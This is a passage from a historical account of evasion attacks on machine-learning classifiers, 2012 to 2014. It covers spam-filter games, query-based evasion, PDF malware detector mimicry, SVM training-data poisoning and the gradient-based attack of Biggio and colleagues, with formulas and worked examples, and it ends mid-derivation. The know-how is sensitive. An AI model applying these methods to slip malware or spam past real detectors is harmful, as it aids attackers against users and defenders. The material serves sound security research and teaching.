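# The parallel discovery of evasion attacks in machine-learning security and deep learning, 2012 to 2014

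## Two research communities and one weakness

In 2013, within a few months of each other, two groups of researchers published methods for making a trained classifier give wrong answers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Both methods use calculus to work out how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the input, then change the input in the direction that moves the output most toward a wrong answer.

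The first method came from computer security, where Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) applied it to detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied it to deep networks that recognise images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and called the altered images "adversarial examples".

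Neither paper cites the other. The security paper could not have, because it came out first. Szegedy and colleagues list thirteen references, none of them on security. The two bibliographies share no entries. The closest overlap is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which both groups used but credited to different publications by Yann LeCun and co-authors. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the security paper, describe a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises in their survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), though who should get the credit was later disputed.

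### Scores and boundaries

A classifier works on a list of numbers, called features, that represents an input such as an email or a photograph. For an email, the features might be counts of particular words; for a greyscale image, they are usually the brightness values of the pixels. Most classifiers turn this list, x, into a continuous score g(x), the discriminant function, and then compare the score with a threshold. In the convention of Biggio and colleagues, a score below zero means "legitimate" and anything else means "malicious". The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. The label changes abruptly at that boundary, but the score usually slopes, and both groups exploited this slope.

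The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant: g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Its boundary is a straight line when there are two features, and a plane or hyperplane when there are more.

A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. It can be linear. It can also use a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two inputs are, and then the score becomes

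g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here the xᵢ are training examples, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and the αᵢ are weights learned in training. A new file scores high if it resembles known malicious files more than known legitimate ones. The popular RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), decreases as the distance between the two inputs grows, at a rate set by γ. Because the score now depends on nearness to many separate examples, the boundary can bend and even enclose a cluster of them.

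A neural network can also produce a curved boundary, using hidden layers of units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a non-linear function, often the S-shaped sigmoid; the output unit does the same with the values of the hidden units. The networks in the security paper had one hidden layer. Their output lies between 0 and 1, so in practice the threshold falls within that range and not at zero. A deep network has many hidden layers, and one built for image recognition has a separate output for every category, with the highest output giving the prediction. Because there is no single g(x) when there are many categories, Szegedy and colleagues used the loss, a number that is small when the network gives a chosen label a high probability. Like g(x), the loss is continuous and has a slope.

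### Two gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that can vary. Machine learning mostly uses gradients to adjust weights during training, but the attacks of 2013 used the gradient with respect to the input. These two gradients are easy to confuse, and a toy example with two features shows the difference.

With its current weights, a hypothetical spam filter scores each message as g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3, where x₁ counts the word "prize" and x₂ counts the word "meeting". A message that contains "prize" three times and "meeting" once scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the filter marks it as spam.

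Suppose first that the message was legitimate and the filter is still in training. The training algorithm holds the message fixed and computes how the score changes with each of the two weights. For a linear score, those slopes are the features, (3, 1). A step of 0.1 against that gradient moves the weights from 2 and −1 to 1.7 and −1.1, which lowers the message's score to 1. Training repeats such corrections over many messages.

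Now suppose that the filter is finished, with its weights fixed at 2 and −1, and that the message really is spam. The sender computes how the score changes with each of the two features. These slopes are the weights, (2, −1), and together they form the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. To lower the score, the sender changes each feature in the opposite direction, removing one "prize" and adding one "meeting". The unchanged filter gives the new message a score of 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 and passes it as legitimate.

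For a linear classifier, the input gradient is the same everywhere, so it is almost trivial to calculate. With a curved boundary, the gradient depends on the current input, and the attacker has to recompute it after every small step. Biggio and colleagues wrote out the formulas. For an SVM with a kernel, the input gradient is Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ). With the RBF kernel, each ∇k equals −2γ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ), a vector that points from the current input towards the training example xᵢ and shrinks towards zero when the two are very far apart. Malicious examples therefore contribute vectors pointing towards themselves, and legitimate examples contribute vectors pointing away. The attacker lowers the score by moving the input in the direction opposite to the sum.

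For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the slope for feature i is

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ.

vₖᵢ is the weight that links feature i to hidden unit k, δₖ(1 − δₖ) is the steepness of that unit's sigmoid at its current output δₖ, and wₖ is the unit's weight in the final sum. The factor in front is the steepness of the output sigmoid. It is close to zero when g is near 0 or 1, where the network is most certain, so the slope can nearly vanish there.

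In a deep network, the standard way to compute the gradients needed for training is backpropagation, which applies the same chain rule backward through every layer. Continuing one step further, past the first layer of weights to the input pixels, gives the input gradient, so anyone equipped to train a deep network in 2013 had nearly everything needed to attack one.

A gradient, though, only describes the effect of small changes to the input, so an attacker who follows it downhill can get stuck in a flat region before the label changes. It also doesn't show whether the altered input still makes sense as an email or still works as malware. The attacker has to enforce that separately, usually by limiting what can change and by how much.

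### Measuring the change and the error

Any such limit needs a measure of distance between the original input and the altered one. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. In the toy message above, removing one word and adding another gives an L1 distance of 2 and an L2 distance of about 1.41.

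Of two changes to an image, the one that is smaller in L1 can be larger in L2. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and both groups scaled each pixel's brightness to between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both measures. Shifting every pixel by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, is a change of 7.84 in L1 but only 0.28 in L2. A limit on L1 therefore favours large changes to a few features, while a limit on L2 permits tiny changes to all of them. Biggio and Roli compare the visual effect of the first to salt-and-pepper noise and that of the second to a slight blur.

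Biggio and colleagues used L1, which suits PDF files because the features in their study were keyword counts. If the attacker can only add keywords, an L1 distance of 10 between a file and its altered version means ten added keywords. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change in L2. In their MNIST tables, they report it as a per-pixel average, dividing the sum of the squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root. The faint shift in the last paragraph would appear there as 0.01.

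In security, the "positive" class is the malicious one. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a false positive as a harmless input that the classifier flags and a false negative as a hostile input that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of hostile inputs missed. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other, so either rate means little alone. Biggio and colleagues therefore fixed the false positive rate at 0.5 per cent and then measured false negatives.

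An evasion attack alters an input to a finished classifier, as the spammer did above, while a poisoning attack alters the training data so that the classifier itself is faulty. Barreno and colleagues used the terms "exploratory" and "causative" for roughly this division, and gave an example of poisoning. Some filters look only at which words occur, not at their order, so a spammer who plans a campaign can rearrange the words of the sales pitch into an innocuous message and send that first. If the filter retrains on that message as legitimate mail, it learns to treat the pitch as harmless before the pitch arrives. Both gradient methods of 2013 were evasion attacks.

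### The same distribution, or an opponent

Standard machine learning assumes stationarity, meaning that the data a classifier processes in use come from the same probability distribution as its training data. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) separate this assumption into two conditions. The proportion of each class must stay the same, and so must the distribution of features within each class. When spammers rewrite their messages, they break the second condition for spam but not for legitimate mail.

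Test scores depend on the assumption for their meaning. A researcher trains a classifier on part of the collected data and counts its errors on the part held back. If future inputs resemble the held-back ones, the count is a fair estimate of future performance. But it is an average over inputs as they normally occur, so very rare inputs barely affect it, however badly the classifier handles them. An opponent can seek out exactly those inputs, so even an accurate average can be a poor guide to performance under attack.

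By 2012 a community of security researchers had formed around this problem. They worked on spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detection and biometric identification, where an attacker benefits from every miss. Barreno and colleagues called the broken stationarity assumption "the crux of the secure learning problem". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) described an emerging field that studied learning "against an adversarial opponent". Biggio, Fumera and Roli wanted designers to find likely attacks by simulating them before releasing a classifier, starting from an explicit account of what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. They distinguished this from handling ordinary drift in the data over time, where the designer mainly needs to know how quickly the classifier recovers after a change.

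Many of these people knew one another. Schloss Dagstuhl's web page for *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, a workshop held in Germany in September 2012, lists 29 participants. They include six of the 2013 security paper's eight authors and none of the deep-learning paper's seven. That absence proves little, since few object-recognition researchers had a reason to attend a security workshop. The workshop also gave some attention to images. In its manifesto, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) listed computer vision among further areas where security problems might arise, "particularly in the context of biometrics".

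Researchers in object recognition were focused on a yearly competition to sort images into 1,000 categories. The organisers of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, had run it since 2010. Deep networks were out of fashion when it began. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered one in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012. That team's network, AlexNet, won. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a design with 60 million adjustable parameters and five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

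The contest's main measure, top-5 error, counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is missing from a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports an error of 16.4 per cent for AlexNet and 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The previous year's best entry had an error of 25.8 per cent on a slightly different set of categories, so the older methods seem to have largely stalled. In 2013 the large majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, also co-wrote the December 2013 paper on adversarial examples.

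The contest had no opponent. The organisers gathered new test images, but they drew them from Flickr and other search engines, as they had the training images, and had people label them by similar procedures. They designed the contest so that stationarity held, which was sensible for comparing recognition methods.

The two communities did share some ground. Biggio and Roli point out that NIPS, the conference where the AlexNet paper appeared, had hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007. Deep-learning researchers also expected a network to give the correct label a high probability for any image within a small radius of a training image, because a change too slight to see does not turn one object into another. Szegedy and colleagues spelled out this expectation in order to test it. High accuracy on the ImageNet test set was not direct evidence for it, since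 two separate photographs almost never differ by so little.

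## Spam filters and a PDF detector: what security researchers knew by early 2013

Spammers were evading filters by trial and error before researchers had a theory of evasion. They inserted words that seldom occur in spam or broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation, and when filters were updated to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a formal game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) and worked out the spammer's best move.

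### The filter and the spammer as players

In this game, the filter's designer gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, most of all from blocking a legitimate email. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through but loses something with every alteration, because a heavily altered message no longer sells the product. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows the other's gains and losses, and that the spammer also knows everything the filter has learned.

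They chose a naive Bayes filter, then the usual kind for spam. It learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words of a message as independent pieces of evidence. In logarithms, the evidence adds up:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

This makes naive Bayes a linear classifier, because each word shifts the score by a fixed amount whatever else the message contains. The spammer calculates how far the score is above the threshold and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that closes the gap. If that set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the message unaltered. This search for the smallest change that alters the label is a minimum-distance attack, with the spammer's cost as the distance.

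When changes carry different penalties for the spammer, finding the set with the smallest total penalty that evades the filter is as hard as the knapsack problem, though Dalvi and colleagues could approximate the answer closely by rounding the scores. When every added word carries the same penalty, the problem is easy. Because the words' effects on the score add up, the spammer can start with the word that has the most negative weight and work down the list until the label changes. Suppose a spam message scores 1.5 above the threshold, and the filter gives "meeting" a weight of −1, "agenda" −0.6 and "thanks" −0.1. Adding "meeting" and "agenda" brings the message to 0.1 below the threshold, so it passes. No other two of these words would be enough. The weights are also the filter's input gradient, so the spammer is already using the gradient to choose words.

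Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. They tried three versions of the attack, in which the spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the designer counted a blocked legitimate email as ten times worse than a missed spam.

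| Spammer's method | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty extra words were enough to make the ordinary filter useless. For each message it receives, the filter in the last column looks for spam messages that an optimal spammer would have turned into that message, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. A spammer who disguises a message at the lowest cost tends to end up just past the old boundary, so the filter treats messages there as more suspect. The recovery is impressive, but the filter was designed for the exact strategy the spammer used in this test and was given the spammer's costs.

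Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns, with the spammer restricted to adding words. Once spammers had used the most legitimate-looking words, a retrained filter no longer counted them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammers dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate mail again, and the cycle repeated without ever settling. Others developed the game-theoretic approach further, but by 2013 Biggio and colleagues considered real attackers' constraints too complicated for the existing games and simulated attacks instead.

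### Evasion without seeing the weights

A real spammer rarely knows the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and assumed instead that the attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and tries to get a version of the ideal spam message through with close to the smallest possible change. Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages this takes.

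If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can recover the weights of a linear filter almost exactly. The attacker first turns the blocked message into the passed one by changing a single feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the label must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then adjusts that feature until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary. Starting from a point at a known distance from the boundary, the attacker varies each of the other features separately and records how far it has to move before the label changes. A short distance means a large weight. Once the weights are known, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, since changing any other feature would cost more for the same reduction in the filter's score.

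Spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, which rules out such fine adjustments. Lowd and Meek proved that in this case even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the label is computationally intractable in general, but they also gave a method that lets an attacker do well without knowing all the weights. It starts from the legitimate message and counts each difference from the ideal spam as one change. It then undoes changes one at a time, or swaps two of them for a single new one, as long as the filter still passes the result. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would outweigh the two least useful ones in the current message, and the method would have made that swap.

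Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum-entropy filter, which learns its weights by logistic regression. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 23 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum-entropy filter. It also needed a median of 261,000 test messages for the first filter and 119,000 for the second, which would be hard to send unnoticed. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced the number of test messages to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the attacks had to change a few more words. In the worst case, an attack changed 50 per cent more words than necessary. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of maximum-entropy runs in which the attack failed at the first step, because swapping words in the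 body of the message never changed the label.

A spammer with many messages to send would prefer a single list of words to add to all of them. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared ways to build one. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already adding them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With these, a spammer who never tested the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. That figure depends on the source of the words. Using a list from Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy, and without feedback would not know which list to use. A spammer who could send test messages needed at most 30 words against either filter.

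On ordinary mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes. But some of its weights were much larger. Its most legitimate-looking word alone supplied 63 per cent of the reduction in spam score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. This made it more vulnerable to an attacker who could find such words. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests.

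In 2006, *Can machine learning be secure?*, by Marco Barreno and co-authors, classified attacks on machine learning in three ways. The first was whether an attack affects the training data. The second was whether it targets integrity, by letting hostile inputs through, or availability, by making the system useless to its legitimate users. The third was whether it is aimed at particular inputs or is indiscriminate. Under this scheme, the spam attacks were exploratory attacks on integrity, meaning that they got spam through without affecting the training data. Biggio and Roli still based their own classification on the scheme in 2017.

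### From straight boundaries to convex ones

Lowd and Meek's guarantees for spam filters relied on a linear boundary. Blaine Nelson and his co-authors extended them to a larger family, convex-inducing classifiers, first in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) and then in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010, published in a journal in 2012). These classifiers divide the possible inputs into two sets, at least one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The family includes linear classifiers, since both sides of a plane are convex, and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it.

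Nelson and his co-authors searched directly for an input on the other side of the boundary that differed little from the one the attacker wanted to use. This avoided mapping the boundary itself, which is hard for a general convex set. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) notes that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required precision.

Convexity makes this possible because a few queries can determine the label of a whole region. Suppose the set of flagged inputs is convex and cost is the L1 distance from the attacker's ideal input. The inputs within cost C form a diamond-shaped region around that ideal. With two features the diamond has four corners, and with d features it has 2d, each reached by changing one feature up or down by C. The attacker queries the corners. If one passes, it is an evasion at cost C. If the classifier flags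 them all, convexity implies that it flags everything between them too, so no evasion has a cost of C or less. By raising or lowering C and repeating the test, the attacker soon gets close to the minimum cost. If the set of legitimate inputs is the convex one, the attacker needs a different search.

The argument fails when neither the malicious set nor the legitimate set is convex. An SVM with an RBF kernel can produce this situation by enclosing several separate clusters of malicious examples, with legitimate regions between them. Every corner of the diamond could then be flagged as malicious while the middle of one face contains a legitimate region, which queries at the corners would miss. Lowd and Meek had already described an extreme case, a classifier that accepts only two inputs as legitimate. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other, which may be better for the attacker,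 only by luck or exhaustive search.

These results concern guarantees for an attacker who sees only a classifier's labels. They don't show that a particular nonlinear classifier is hard to evade, least of all for an attacker who can compute its score. But they left published evasion methods "limited to linear and convex-inducing classifiers", as Biggio and colleagues put it.

### Gradient ascent on a training point

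Researchers in this area first used gradients in 2012, in an attack on training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) considered an attacker who can add an example to an SVM's training data. The attacker copies an example from one class, labels it as the other, and then uses gradients to adjust its features so that the trained SVM is as inaccurate as possible.

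To measure the damage, the attacker holds a separate set of labelled examples, the validation set, and computes the SVM's loss on it:

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here x_c is the planted example, and f is the score function of an SVM whose training data include it. Each validation example xₖ has a true label yₖ of +1 or −1, and adds to the loss L if the SVM misclassifies it or classifies it correctly by too small a margin. The attacker moves x_c a small step in the direction that raises L fastest, retrains the SVM and repeats.

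The difficulty is that x_c affects L only through training. Moving x_c changes the trained SVM's weights αᵢ and constant b, which determine the scores of all the other examples. Biggio and colleagues calculated those changes from the equations that every optimal SVM satisfies. The solution shifts smoothly for small moves of x_c, so they didn't have to retrain the SVM for every possible direction. Like the 2013 evasion attack, the method needs the derivative of the kernel, which they wrote out for the linear, polynomial and RBF cases.

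Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images and a linear kernel. In the runs they illustrated, a single planted image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less harm. The attack gradually made each planted image look more like the digit it was labelled as, so the lower part of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1. The attacker knew all the training data, which they conceded was generally unrealistic. The results also varied a good deal from run to run because the samples were so small.

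This attack was poisoning, as the paper's title indicates, not evasion. The altered image went into the training set, and the errors appeared on unaltered test images. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) makes the same distinction.

Some accounts nevertheless date gradient-based evasion to 2012. This paper is a likely reason, though that is an inference from its overlap with the 2013 evasion paper. All three of its authors also co-wrote the 2013 paper, and both papers use gradients and MNIST digits. The 2012 date is correct for a gradient attack on an SVM's training data, but the earlier paper contains no gradient attack on inputs to a trained classifier.

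### A detector with a curved boundary

In early 2013, *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) gave some experimental support to the idea that a nonlinear classifier could resist evasion. A PDF file is organised as a tree of objects. The paper's detector ignored the objects' content and recorded only which of 6,087 paths through the tree were present. Paths that launch a script when the document opens are typical of malware, while paths for metadata or a page count suggest an ordinary document, since malware writers tend to leave these out. An SVM with an RBF kernel caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,800 harmless ones.

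Šrndić and Laskov then tried to defeat their own detector. They assumed an attacker who knows the trained model completely, and wrote that an attacker without such access could collect similar files and train a surrogate classifier. In their attack, the attacker could add paths to a malicious file but not remove any, because removing them might break the exploit.

Šrndić and Laskov had also trained a decision tree, which classifies a file through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, and adding a single path was enough to fool it. The method used against the spam filters also fooled a linear SVM. It adds the path with the most negative weight first, then continues down the list. The modified file that fooled the linear SVM did not fool the RBF version, and no simple ranking of paths worked there either, because a path has no fixed weight in that model. Finding the best additions is instead a non-convex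 optimisation problem, so a search can get stuck at a point that is only locally the best. They considered this "fundamentally harder".

So they turned to mimicry, making a malicious file resemble a harmless one. They trained an RBF SVM on 10,000 files, half of them malicious, and tested it on another 10,000. They picked the harmless test file that the SVM classified most confidently as harmless, and copied all its features into the feature lists of the 5,000 malicious test files. The SVM missed 28 of the malicious files before the attack and 30 after it. The same attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time against a linear SVM.

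The paper reports a success rate of 0.025 per cent against the RBF version, and later authors have repeated the figure, but the counts, two extra misses in 5,000 files, give 0.04 per cent. Both rates are tiny, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the contrast with the linear SVM.

Šrndić and Laskov said they had no rigorous mathematical explanation for the result. Their intuition was that the attacker controls features only loosely related to those the RBF SVM effectively uses after its nonlinear transformation. After comparing it with the linear SVM, they concluded more firmly that its robustness "must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation". They also suggested that classifiers that are easy to interpret may be easy to evade for that reason, and described the RBF SVM as "almost immune to sophisticated attack scenarios".

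That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The attacker was assumed to know the whole model, but the attack used the SVM only once, to choose the harmless file. It then made the same large change to every malicious file, without checking whether a smaller or different change would work better. This approach suits a linear SVM because each added path shifts the score by a fixed weight. A file that looks very harmless to the SVM has many paths with negative weights, so copying them all usually lowers the score a lot.

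With an RBF kernel, the effect of adding a path depends on which paths the file already has. When features are only present or absent, the squared distance in the kernel is the number of paths on which two files differ, so adding a path moves the file closer to some training examples and farther from others. A path that lowers the score on its own may raise it in combination with others, if the combination resembles known malware. Copying every path from a harmless file can therefore push the malicious file past a region where a few well-chosen additions would have evaded detection. If the harmless file has 50 paths that the malicious one lacks, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose which to add, and the experiment tried only adding them all.

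Non-convexity gives only limited protection. It can prevent an attacker from finding the evasion that requires the fewest changes, or from proving that none exists, but the attacker needs only one input that the detector classifies as benign. The RBF score has a gradient everywhere, so an attacker who knows the model can use the gradient to lower the score, one addition at a time. In the poisoning attack that Laskov had helped develop a year earlier, gradient ascent found good local maxima on a surface that was also non-convex.

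The PDF paper itself contained hints that malicious files could lie on the wrong side of the curved boundary. During a ten-week trial with weekly retraining, the detector suddenly missed 37 per cent of one week's malware. Nearly all of the missed files belonged to a group of 1,842 with identical structure, which fell just on the harmless side of the boundary. The detector easily caught a second group that had the same paths plus eleven more. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that one source had generated both groups automatically. They did not suggest that anyone had designed the files to evade this detector, and retraining fixed the problem.

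Their attacker also always started with a malicious file and tried to disguise it. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, did the opposite. They hid malicious content inside a harmless file, so that most of its structure was genuine, and defeated several published PDF detectors. They called this "reverse mimicry".

The attack's failure did not show that other attacks would fail, and mimicry by wholesale copying was a weak test of a curved boundary. Šrndić and Laskov soon helped run a stronger test, in a 2013 paper they wrote with Biggio and colleagues, using an attack that followed the gradient of the RBF score.

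## The 2013 gradient attack on malware detectors and digits

Biggio and colleagues published their gradient attack in the proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference held in Prague from 23 to 27 September 2013. In their 2017 survey, Biggio and Roli wrote that the idea came from reading Šrndić and Laskov's paper on the PDF detector, in which mimicry almost never fooled the SVM with an RBF kernel. Šrndić and Laskov had suggested that the kernel's nonlinear transformation was "mathematically hard to invert". Biggio and Roli thought the failed attack looked like one made for linear classifiers, and they asked what would happen if an attacker designed one for the nonlinear classifier.

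Such an attacker has to find out which features matter most for a particular file, and can do so using the input gradient. This requires differentiating the nonlinear transformation, but not inverting it. Biggio and Roli had already formulated the attack on linear classifiers as making the score as low as possible with a limited amount of change, and they extended this formulation to the nonlinear case.

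This account dates from four years after the event. Biggio's slides for a keynote in October 2025 follow the same order, from a linear spam filter to the passage in the PDF paper and then to the gradient attack, but he is hardly an independent source. The gradient attack paper cites Šrndić and Laskov only for their work on detection and doesn't mention the claim about robustness. The omission is easy to understand, since both were coauthors of that paper. The dates at least fit the account, because the PDF paper appeared early in 2013.

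### Golland's discriminative direction

In the 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues credited a different source, describing their approach as "inspired by Golland's discriminative directions technique". Several of them used the stronger phrase "derived from" in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. Golland had proposed the technique more than ten years earlier, in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, as a way to interpret a trained SVM in a setting with no adversary.

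Golland had outlines of the hippocampus, a brain structure, from scans of people with schizophrenia and of a matched control group. An SVM with an RBF kernel could learn to separate the two groups, but it didn't show doctors how the shapes differed. Golland therefore looked for the small change that would make one person's hippocampus look more like those in the other group, without changing anything unrelated to the difference.

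A kernel implicitly maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. The SVM's boundary is flat in that space, and a vector w is perpendicular to it. The score depends only on how far Φ(x) lies along w. Ideally, a change to x would move Φ(x) only along w, but with most kernels no change does. Golland considered all small changes dx of a fixed length and split each resulting movement of Φ(x) into a part along w and a part e perpendicular to it. The discriminative direction is the dx with the smallest e.

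Finding the discriminative direction generally requires solving an eigenvector problem at every input. This is much easier when all changes dx of the same length move Φ(x) the same distance, as Golland proved they do for linear and RBF kernels. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of e and of the movement along w then add up to the same total for all these changes, so the change with the smallest e also moves Φ(x) farthest along w. That change alters the score fastest, so the discriminative direction is the input gradient.

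Polynomial kernels of degree two or more generally lack this property, so their gradient may also include changes that Golland would have counted as irrelevant. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient with these kernels anyway. An attacker only needs to lower the score and has no particular reason to avoid irrelevant changes.

In the schizophrenia study, the main deformation was in the head of the hippocampus, and the examples nearest the boundary all gave nearly the same deformation. Golland needed only the direction at each chosen example, although a footnote mentions animating the shape as it deforms. The attackers in the 2013 paper take a step in that direction, recompute the gradient and continue until they reach the limit on how far they may change the example or the score stops falling. Golland also found that an RBF classifier's gradient could be very small for examples far from the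 boundary, in one illustration about a tenth of its size at the boundary. Golland took this as a useful sign that those examples carried less information about the boundary, but an attacker starting from one of them would have trouble following such a small gradient.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

The paper starts with assumptions about the attacker, following the framework of Biggio, Fumera and Roli. The attacker's goal is to get a malicious sample past the classifier. Any score below zero would do, but Biggio and colleagues pointed out that the defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly. If an altered file scores −0.01, lowering the threshold to −0.05 catches it but also flags a few more legitimate files. An altered file that scores −1.5 would still get through.

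They therefore chose a maximum-confidence attack, which searches within a fixed limit on changes for the input that the classifier misclassifies with the greatest confidence. The earlier attacks on spam filters were mostly minimum-distance attacks, in which the spammer stops as soon as the label changes. Biggio (2022) gives a further reason in the course slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the boundary is has a better chance of crossing it by going well beyond its estimated position.

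An attacker may know some or all of the training data, the features, the type of classifier, its trained weights, or the labels it gives to chosen inputs. Biggio and colleagues studied two cases. In both, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier. With perfect knowledge, the attacker also knows the trained model and can compute g(x) and its gradient exactly. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate classifier on them and follows the gradient of the surrogate's score ĝ(x), an estimate of g(x).

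Most earlier work on evasion let the attacker change every feature freely as long as the total change stayed small. Biggio and colleagues argued that many real applications restrict the attacker more. Removing content from a malicious PDF, for instance, may break the file, and adding content can change several features at once.

The budget is a maximum distance, d_max, between the original sample and the altered one. How it is measured depends on the application. For a message, it could be the number of words changed. A designer can start at d_max = 0, which is an ordinary accuracy test, then raise it step by step and plot the share of malicious samples missed. Biggio and Roli call the result a security evaluation curve. If one classifier is more accurate than another on unaltered samples, it can still miss more malicious samples than the other as d_max rises, so a designer who tests only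 at d_max = 0 could pick the wrong one.

### The objective and the mimicry term

In its basic form, the attack is a constrained minimisation problem. For a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker looks for

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

With perfect knowledge, ĝ equals g. The attacker can add constraints, such as keeping a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1 or preventing a count from falling below its original value.

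For a curved boundary, gradient descent may not find the lowest score within the budget, or even a score below zero. Biggio and colleagues gave a reason besides the usual problem of local minima. A discriminant function estimates how likely an input is to be malicious given its features, but not how common inputs with those features are. In regions where the training data had no examples of either class, training does little to constrain the score, and gradient descent can easily end up there.

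In an RBF SVM, every kernel value k(x, xᵢ) is close to zero when x is far from all the training examples, so the score is close to the constant b. If b is negative, the classifier accepts any input far enough from the training examples as legitimate. If b is positive, it still classifies such inputs as malicious, and the attacker has almost no gradient to follow.

A toy detector with one feature can illustrate this. Suppose it has one malicious training example at 0 and one legitimate example at 4, and the score is

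g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 4)²) + 0.2.

The attacker's sample starts at x = −0.5, where the score is about 0.98. The score falls to the left, away from the malicious example, so gradient descent moves the sample left. The score never drops below 0.2, however far the sample moves. The legitimate region begins at about x = 2.7, on the other side of the malicious example, and the attacker can reach it only by letting the score rise at first.

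To steer the search towards such regions, Biggio and colleagues added a mimicry term to the objective, which became

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

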